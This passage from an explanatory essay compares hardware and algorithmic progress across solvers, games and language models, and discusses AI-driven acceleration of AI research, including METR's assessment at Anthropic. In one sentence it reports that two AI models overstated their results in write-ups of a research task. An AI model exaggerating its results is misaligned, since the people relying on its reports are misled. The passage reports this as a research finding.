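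This result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because each study leaves out what the other measures. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and text for every run, so their results could not reflect either of the two big scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text and measured how well it predicted more of that text, so they could not measure the benefit of better data, which is much larger on tests of knowledge and reasoning than on predicting a fixed sample.

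Which data is better also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

The gain from better data may also shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large model can learn from both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Patel and Han add that much research on model design has aimed to keep very large runs from failing, and small experiments don't measure this benefit.

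### GPT-2's performance for $73

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five parts:

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning methods | The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, then probably less than tenfold since 2018 |
| Methods that let models handle longer texts | Very important, but no figure |
| Fitting programs to particular hardware | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
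| Better data, including answers from larger models | Important, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use, such as learning from human feedback, reasoning and tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Gains in the hardware row are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. According to figures from another commenter, large training runs used about 30% of capacity in 2019, 46% in 2022 and around 40% in 2024. Programmers have worked hard to improve this, but mostly to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grow.

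To check the breakdown, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. Training nanochat costs $73, for three hours on eight H100s. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning methods, 2.5 to fitting the program to the hardware and 8 to better data.

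Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that the breakdown is plausible. The 600 is also a fall in cost, so it can't be compared directly with the estimates for compute. The factors for learning methods and data do reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold and well below the threefold that forecasters often assume, although the 1.7 and 1.57 both concern models that are tiny by current standards.

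The effects of data and methods are hard to separate even for well-documented models. The commenter who supplied the capacity figures notes that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design clearly explains the difference. Byrnes suspects the data, since Gopher's developer, DeepMind, had about 20 times as much text from books, but accepts that undisclosed methods could also explain it. Another reader objects to the division itself, because practice problems for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, were of little use for language models until researchers found a way to train on them. On this view, the gains depend on both the data and the method.

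Anson Ho accepts much of this criticism in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that their design differences could explain so large a gain. Ho thinks data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but that neither fully accounts for the measured rates. Studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still find fast progress, which is some evidence against the data explanation. Scale-dependence does not easily explain why models improved considerably in the year before the essay, when training compute grew little. Better data and new kinds of training explain that improvement more easily.

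### Advances that need large training runs

If the most valuable methods help most in large runs, researchers may need large runs to recognise them. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until runs are large. From published results, they estimate efficiency gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. Gains from compute-independent advances are much smaller, such as 1.7 times for rotary position encoding.

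They then tested some of these methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
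| Three compute-independent methods together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, but neither reached a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show that they helped. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their value in a model only about twice as large. The reported losses are also inconsistent with the reported gains. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Because the experiment used only two model sizes and stopped training early, its results are weak evidence for the classification.

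Multi-query attention is also a poor test case because its main purpose is to make finished models faster, which a test of training efficiency doesn't measure. It shares some of the stored attention data, and in its inventor's tests it made part of text generation 12 times as fast.

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, concluded in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the leading runs of 2025. Researchers can discover a method at small scale even if it is most valuable at large scale, provided that they can predict how its advantage will grow.

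The LSTM experiments support the commenter. Sanderson and colleagues write that LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers at small scales. But Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer well ahead even in their smallest comparisons, and its steeper slope was visible within a few days of training on eight older GPUs. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of an advance that needed large runs, because it made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

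Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100s. Such an experiment may be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain, but few outside researchers could afford it.

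## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

In most fields that researchers have measured, better algorithms and faster hardware contributed roughly equally to progress. If algorithms improve mainly because hardware does, a slowdown in AI compute would slow algorithmic progress too. If the two are independent, algorithms could keep improving without more compute.

### Hardware and algorithms side by side

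For integer programs, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses them, cites a 780,000-fold gain from algorithms between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold gain from hardware starting in 1993. For image recognition, *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes an OpenAI comparison in which algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold, while Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would have cut the cost 11-fold. The table compares these figures with those for the other fields and shows algorithmic shares on a logarithmic scale. A dash means nobody has expressed the gain as a single factor.

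| Case | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% | Assumes the best of three methods for each problem |
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% | New solvers could use eight cores |
| Integer programs | 1991–2015 | 570,000 | 780,000 | 51% | Probably a product of many separate comparisons |
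| Integer programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% | Omits problems the old solvers never finished |
| SAT solvers | 1999–2019 | – | – | – | Either change alone gave 124 solved problems, but nobody checked the answers |
| Chess | 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 63% | The new engine's network needed training compute |
| Go | Three decades to 2013 | – | – | About half | Rough estimate from ratings |
| Factoring | 1990–2009 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 52% | Either factor could be off by ten times |
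| Magnet simulations | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million | 70% | From a report promoting simulations |
| 113 algorithm families | 1940s–2019 | – | 15% a year (median, a million items) | Under half | Covers only exact methods and worst cases |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 11 | 44 | 61% | Hardware gain assumes Moore's law |
| Language models | Yearly, 2020s | 5 | 3 to 10 | 41–59% | Hardware gain is mostly higher spending |

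Most of the shares are close to half, but similar shares can come from very different algorithmic gains. If hardware improves by a factor of 1,000, any algorithmic gain between about 32-fold and a million-fold gives algorithms a share between a third and two-thirds.

The shares also don't show how much the pace of progress varied. Ho and colleagues write that algorithmic gains in computing are often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years. Linear programming kept up that pace until 2004. But in the comparison of 2001 with 2020, integer programming took about three and a half years per doubling and linear programming took about six.

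Hardware gain doesn't mean the same thing in every row. For the solvers of 2001 and 2020, it is the speed-up from one desktop computer to another, which is a doubling about every four years. The 570,000-fold gain implies a doubling every 14 months, which is more plausible for supercomputers with ever more processors. For language models, most of the growth in compute comes from buying more chips. If hardware gain included only the improvement in chips, which is 49% a year per dollar, software progress of three- to tenfold a year would have a share of 73–85%. AI therefore fits the pattern of similar gains from hardware and software only if higher spending counts as a hardware gain.

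The same issue affects image recognition. Epoch AI's study of that field compares the contribution of algorithms with that of all the growth in compute and data, and attributes about 45% of progress to algorithms and 10% to data.

### Jumps, hard problems and programs that suit their machines

Several fields had a large jump followed by years of refinement. In integer solvers, the jump came when cutting planes made one release of CPLEX about ten times faster. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds that no single technique explains the total gain.

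The techniques also depend on each other. Koch and colleagues explain that one preprocessing step may remove variables, which allows another to remove more. In other cases two techniques do much the same job, so switching one off makes little difference. Researchers have found a similar overlap in language models, where small improvements save less together than their separate gains suggest.

Averages make progress look smoother than it is for any one user. Hernandez and Brown report that integer solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 problems, and attribute part of this regularity to the mix of easy and hard problems. A company with one difficult scheduling problem might see no useful progress for ten years and then have a solver answer it in two minutes. A single AI capability could also appear suddenly while average test scores rise steadily.

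Gains are usually larger on harder problems. Koch and colleagues cite a test in which integer programs ran 12 times faster on average with the 2002 version of CPLEX than with the 1997 version. Those that had taken more than 27 hours ran 528 times faster. Over the next ten years, the average speedup was a factor of 4.7, but it reached 79 on problems that were hard for the 2002 version.

Part of this difference is a selection effect. Just reordering a problem's variables and constraints can greatly change a solver's running time, so some problems are slow in one version through bad luck and would probably run faster in almost any other. But luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12 versus 528.

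Developers also write programs to suit current machines. A modern processor can execute many instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from memory. Fichte and colleagues mention that SAT solvers take advantage of this by simplifying the formula repeatedly during the search.

In linear programming, developers are now designing methods around GPUs. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) presents a solver that was 2.6 times as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method on 992 linear programs. At a much tighter tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it solved 971 of them and was still 2.1 times as fast. Low precision is therefore becoming less of a limitation for GPU solvers. The solver was slower than rival GPU solvers on the 24 large problems in the set.

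### Three explanations for the similar gains

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2013 that the similarity between the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress "cries out for explanation". Huge companies develop chips through close coordination, while small groups who copy each other develop most algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson considers whether both improve quickly because they are digital technologies, but objects that many other digital technologies improve much more slowly.

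Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of better algorithms:

- **Independent insight.** Researchers think of better methods without needing faster computers. If hardware stopped improving, algorithms would continue at about the same pace. The similarity between the two gains would be a coincidence.
- **Insight that pays only at scale.** Some methods have high overheads and become worthwhile only on large problems or fast machines. New programs would then have little advantage on old computers. If hardware stopped improving, progress would end once developers had adopted every method that was useful at the existing scale.
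- **Experiments.** Faster computers let researchers test more ideas. The resulting programs could work well on old computers, because the compute went into finding the method. If hardware stopped improving, progress would slow as researchers ran out of promising ideas they could afford to test.

Factoring is the clearest example of an algorithmic idea that helps only at scale. The number field sieve first appears in the table of factoring records at 130 digits, about where the formulas predict that it becomes faster than the quadratic sieve. In AI, the Transformer's advantage over older networks also grows with scale, although it was already ahead in small experiments.

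Chess better fits the explanation that faster hardware helps by letting developers run more experiments. Stockfish 8 could beat the PC programs of 1997 without modern hardware, but its developers needed modern hardware for their test games. On old hardware, newer SAT solvers also did better than older ones.

Cutting planes are the best evidence for independent insight, since mathematicians worked out the theory decades before commercial developers used it. But good theory doesn't guarantee a fast program. The ellipsoid method's worst-case running time on linear programs grows much more slowly with problem size than the simplex method's, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts.

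In AI, the dispute is mainly about the compute used for experiments. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) reports researcher Ege Erdil's argument that growth in compute drives algorithmic progress, so both should slow when companies can no longer buy much more compute. A commenter on Epoch AI's image-recognition study says that comparing old and new programs is useful for forecasting but can't be used to predict the effect of stopping growth in compute, because researchers find better algorithms by using compute for trial and error.

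In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) offers some evidence against a strict version of this view. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the compute needed for the most demanding improvements doubled every year, and counting improvements gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major advance.

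Selection could also explain much of the similarity. Just under half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson surveyed barely improved. Researchers who study only fields known for progress will rarely see such cases, so they will overestimate how often algorithms kept up with hardware.

### Integer programming as a natural experiment

Hanson's preferred explanation was that progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms. The speed of single processor cores was levelling off while the number of cores kept growing. He therefore predicted that algorithms that run step by step would improve more slowly, while those that can use many cores would improve as fast as before.

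Integer programming is the best test of this because its solvers gain little from extra cores. Their algorithms kept improving. Bixby's figures imply gains of about 90% a year from 1991 to 2007 and 60% a year from 2009 to 2017. Direct comparisons of CPLEX versions show a sharper slowdown, from 64% a year between 1997 and 2002 to 17% a year over the next decade. However, the earlier period includes the jump produced by cutting planes, and the later figure is too low because the 2002 version reached the time limit on 732 of the 2,928 problems, compared with 87 for its successor.

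The standard methods for linear programming did not improve from 2004 until about 2015, while the same companies kept improving their integer solvers on the same computers. Slower growth in hardware therefore can't by itself explain the stall. A shortage of new ideas for linear programs is at least as likely an explanation, so the stall supports Hanson less than it seems to.

The experiment has limits because hardware kept improving, though more slowly. Koch and colleagues measured a twentyfold hardware gain over about two decades, and memory grew enough for solvers to handle much larger problems. They also couldn't run the new solvers on the old machine, so nobody knows how much of the fiftyfold algorithmic gain would have appeared there. But methods that cut a search from thousands of nodes to one would probably have helped on any machine with enough memory.

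Compute for experiments also kept getting cheaper. A single integer program may gain little from a hundred cores, but a developer testing a change can run a hundred problems at once. With Bixby's limit of 30,000 seconds per problem, testing one solver version on 1,892 problems could take up to 1.8 years on one machine, or about a week on a hundred. Integer programming therefore shows that algorithms can improve without much faster cores, but not what would happen if researchers had no additional compute for experiments, which is the more important question for AI.

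### Can solvers and games be a guide to AI?

Solver developers have worked on the same mathematical problem for decades, while AI developers keep moving to new tasks. Christiano accepts that this makes chess data cleaner than data on image recognition, where researchers have moved on to harder tests. It is unclear whether the resulting error makes AI progress look faster or slower than it is. Epoch AI points out that some improvements on a test such as ImageNet help only with that test, so measured gains can overstate general progress. But a comparison at a fixed level of performance misses the value of new abilities, so it can understate progress.

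AI benchmarks also lack the exact answers that solvers provide. OpenAI notes that efficiency is easier to measure for problems such as sorting, whose difficulty is clear. A solver either proves that a plan is optimal or fails to, while a language model's score can rise because its developers trained it on similar questions. Chess falls in between, since games have definite results but ratings depend on the opponents.

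Traditional solvers also differ from AI in having no training stage. A better cutting plane saves work every time someone runs the program, whereas a better training method saves work mainly when a developer builds a new model. Go programs since AlphaGo are closer to AI in this respect, so KataGo's fiftyfold saving over ELF is probably more relevant to AI training than any of the solver results.

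AI also attracts far more researchers and money than solvers or chess do. This could make its algorithms improve faster, or it could exhaust the easy ideas sooner. To tell which, a forecaster needs to know how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Christiano offered to pay for estimates of the total investment in chess engines for this reason. Grace also wanted to compare progress with effort but found mostly data on results, because effort is harder to measure. The lack of data on effort is probably the most serious weakness of the analogy for predicting the effects of a large increase in research, including research by AI systems.

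A reader of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that Christiano had picked a field with unusually slow and steady progress. The reader argued that in other fields a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that such cases were very rare among problems people already cared about, because researchers had usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. He also argued that machine learning, like chess, advances through many small tricks.

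The survey of algorithm families gives some support to this reply. One family finds the arrangement of a search tree that makes lookups fastest on average when people look up some entries more often than others. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about n² operations for n entries, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about n log n. Nobody has found an exact method with a better growth rate since. The gain over the obvious method is enormous for large problems, but it came before anyone could have built much on the slow version.

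Jumps have been smaller on problems with established users. AI Impacts found no jump in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 that exceeded ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The tenfold jump in CPLEX came when companies already relied on it, but it is far smaller than 20 orders of magnitude. A tenfold jump in AI would still matter, because it would equal one to two years of software progress at rates of three- to tenfold a year.

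## Whether AI progress could depend more on algorithms and less on compute

AI progress could come to depend more on software in three ways, which forecasters sometimes conflate even though the consequences differ. Compute could grow more slowly while software kept improving, which would slow AI progress as a whole. Software progress could speed up, most likely because AI systems take over much of the research. AI progress would then accelerate, and developers with the most chips would probably keep their lead. Or somebody could find a training method that makes large runs unnecessary, which would let developers with few chips compete.

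### How long training compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay on the pace of AI progress, uses an older estimate of three- to fourfold. *Over eight months of progress in two* draws on Anthropic's total supply of chips to guess that the company trained its Claude Mythos model with about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's trend.

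At its rated speed, an A100 would need about 100,000 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so 100,000 of them would need a year. If compute grew fourfold annually for four more years, it would be 256 times greater, and finishing in a year would take 26 million A100s. At 400 watts each, they would use about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but nowhere near 256 times more. Developers would therefore need many more chips and much more electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

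Money is a limit too. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years. *METR Time Horizons* projects that growth will slow after 2030, because continuing would cost trillions of dollars. So far revenue has kept up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. US export controls also restrict Chinese developers' access to the best chips.

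None of these limits would stop compute growth completely. If spending stayed flat, better chips would still increase compute by about 49% a year. Zero growth is an extreme case, closer to what a legal cap on training runs would produce.

### A forecast with and without growth in compute

The table shows how effective compute would grow from a level of 1 today, with two rates each for training compute and software progress:

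| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly software progress | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12 | 1,728 | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 40 | 64,000 | 1.9 |
| None | 3-fold | 3 | 27 | 6.3 |
| None | 10-fold | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 |

If software improves threefold a year, halting fourfold annual growth in compute more than doubles the time to a thousandfold gain. If software improves tenfold a year, the halt adds about 14 months. Tenfold software progress with no growth in compute is nearly as fast as threefold progress with fourfold growth, so uncertainty about the rate of software progress matters about as much as uncertainty about whether compute will grow.

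The two lower rows are probably too optimistic, because they assume that software progress continues at the same rate once compute stops growing. If gains are scale-dependent, part of the measured rate comes from using existing methods in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs puts that part at a factor of about 1.63 a year. Without it, software progress would be 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold, or 6.1-fold instead of tenfold. After three years without growth in compute, effective compute would be about 6 times today's level instead of 27 times, or 230 times instead of 1,000. A thousandfold gain would take 11 years at the lower rate and just under four at the higher one. The two upper rows stay the same, because researchers measured those rates while compute was growing.

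The correction could be too small or too large. Forethought's estimate for runs of a fixed size is similar, at 1.9-fold a year, but it uses the same experiments, and most of the gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers. On the other hand, fixed compute might lead researchers to methods that suit smaller runs, and better training data might keep helping.

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5. OpenAI nevertheless used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of its research, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute again.

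### The speed-up of 2024

Software progress seems to have sped up once already, before AI systems did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the organisation's capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four capability measures fit a pattern in which reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth shows no acceleration.

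*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months before that. After two years at the faster pace, the tasks are about ten times longer than they would have been at the slower pace. The essay treats this as evidence that AI depends less on compute than people had thought, since companies got the extra progress without buying chips faster than before.

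The essay also explains why such a gain might not last. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which at first took a very small share of the compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and reinforcement learning takes 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. The essay therefore predicted that progress would return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, at least, it had not done so by October 2026.

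### Returns to research effort

A longer-lasting speed-up could come from AI systems that do AI research. Better software would let a developer run more or better AI systems of this kind on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. Whether this process accelerates depends mostly on the returns to research effort, r. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines r so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

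Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. If r is 1, total research has to double for efficiency to double. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, total research has to grow by only 41%. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple. With a first doubling that takes 12 months, the later ones take:

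| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 180 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 31 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. With r at 2, the model predicts infinite efficiency after 41 months, so some limit it leaves out must eventually slow progress. When r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly unless the developer adds chips or people.

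Researchers estimate r by comparing past software progress with the growth in research effort. If the total amount of research doubled every year, threefold yearly software progress, which is 1.6 doublings, would mean an r of 1.6. Tenfold progress would mean an r of 3.3. But if research produced only 1.8-fold of the threefold progress and larger training runs produced the rest, r would be about 0.9, which is below the threshold instead of above it.

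Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which in its model leads to an explosion. The first systems able to automate all AI development could then produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Ho says such estimates need two corrections. Many of them assume threefold software progress, while Ho's own guess is tenfold, which Ho says would raise r several-fold, though by the arithmetic above r would only about double. But they also attribute to research effort gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high.

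Whitfill and Cunningham modelled the same feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR's *Notes* for July 2026 describe it as a study of whether the effects could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If researchers misjudge how much compute contributed to past progress, their estimate of r will be wrong too. Another problem is that most of the data concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI systems a developer can use as researchers depends on the compute needed to run them.

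### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's visit to Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Outsiders can check only part of the argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

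METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Other ways of analysing the tests give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

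METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to public tests than its competitors' models are. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less plausible.

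METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so this guess deserves less weight than the measured acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

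Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose compute and software each grew fourfold a year before the acceleration, so effective compute grew 16-fold. Scores on a capability index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling their pace requires squaring the yearly growth in effective compute, to 256-fold. If compute still grows fourfold, software must grow 64-fold. Because 64 is 4³, the pace of software progress has tripled.

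Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then requires nine times as much labour. Applied to METR's range of estimates, the same steps give:

| Pace of overall progress | Pace of software progress | Software progress a year | Labour speed-up required |
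|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 5-fold | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 12-fold | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 49-fold | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 780-fold | 23 times |

Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers must then speed up further to keep the same pace. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report informally. But self-reports are unreliable. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

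Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In July, Kwa, another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps only with that half, the formula Cotra uses for labour and compute gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI-written code may be wordier and some of it is barely useful.

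Under Cotra's assumptions, a labour speed-up of 2.5 would raise the overall pace by only about 30%. That is near METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and well short of a doubling. AI tools improved between July and October, but probably not enough to close the whole gap. The 49-fold yearly software progress in the table is also a reason for caution, since it is at the very top of Ho's range for the industry. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but a true doubling would require either remarkable gains in labour or a stronger effect of labour on progress than the formula implies.

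### AI systems as inventors and as engineers

AI systems currently seem to help more with carrying out research than with inventing new methods. In April 2026 Anthropic said its own acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged very high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. Both observations fit the factoring records and the specialised SAT solvers, where AI models mostly did skilled programming around published methods.

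*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models were given thousands of dollars of compute for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. A single problem can't establish a general rate, and a model directed by a good researcher may contribute more than one working alone. Still, the result is evidence against full automation in 2026, which the feedback model above assumes.

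The NanoGPT speedrun is another place to look for inventions. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In April 2026 METR's staff sorted the contributions into those made by people and those made by AI agents. The contest is useful here because its goal stays fixed and each improvement is public, unlike the redacted evidence from Anthropic. But because the model is small, a method that wins the contest may do nothing for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and methods that help only in very large runs can't be found this way.

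### The compute that experiments need

Even a perfect AI researcher would have to test ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, according to Ho, training on human feedback or on long chains of reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important later. Researchers may have had both ideas early and still needed large models to learn that they worked.

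How far this limits progress depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. Suppose a project takes six weeks of people's work and six weeks of training runs. If AI makes the people ten times as fast and the runs don't change, the project takes 6.6 weeks instead of 12, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives 3.2 times, because it assumes that researchers with more time can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, for example by designing them better. There is some evidence that AI can help with this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

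Barnett's 2025 study of past improvements suggests that the need for experiments would not severely limit progress right away, because the compute required for even the most demanding ones doubled only once a year. If the most demanding improvement now takes 1% of a developer's compute, and that requirement keeps doubling each year while the supply stays fixed, it would take up the whole supply in six or seven years. However, the largest advances may be the ones that need the most compute.

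Growth in compute has also been speeding up research itself. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which gives compute a weight of 0.45 in research and labour 0.55. Tripling a developer's compute every year then multiplies its research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. A freeze on all compute would stop this growth as well as the growth in training runs, so it would slow software progress more than the earlier forecast suggests.

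Automation makes research more dependent on compute in one respect, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on the same kinds of chips that experiments use. A developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among AI researchers, experiments, the next training run and paying customers. Software could come to account for most of the measured progress, while how much of it each developer makes still depends on how many chips they have.

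### Many researchers at once

Adding AI researchers is less useful than speeding each one up by the same factor, because the extra researchers work in parallel. Cotra stresses that the tenfold labour speed-up means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, rather than ten times as many researchers. A team of ten usually achieves much less than ten times as much as one person. If output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, matching a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as many.

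Phil Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI applies this to full automation. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well a developer can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion lack a measure of this ability. Some research can't be divided, for example when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Integer solvers gain little from extra processor cores for a similar reason. But AI systems may coordinate better than people, since copies of one model can share everything they have learned. A faster model also shortens the steps that have to happen in order.

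An improved method also produces better AI researchers only after someone has trained a new model with it, which can take months. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists retraining as a possible bottleneck, along with diminishing returns and expensive experiments, and concludes that none of them is decisive. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, and seeing no bottlenecks at twice the old pace is only weak evidence that none would appear at ten times that pace.

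### What forecasters expect

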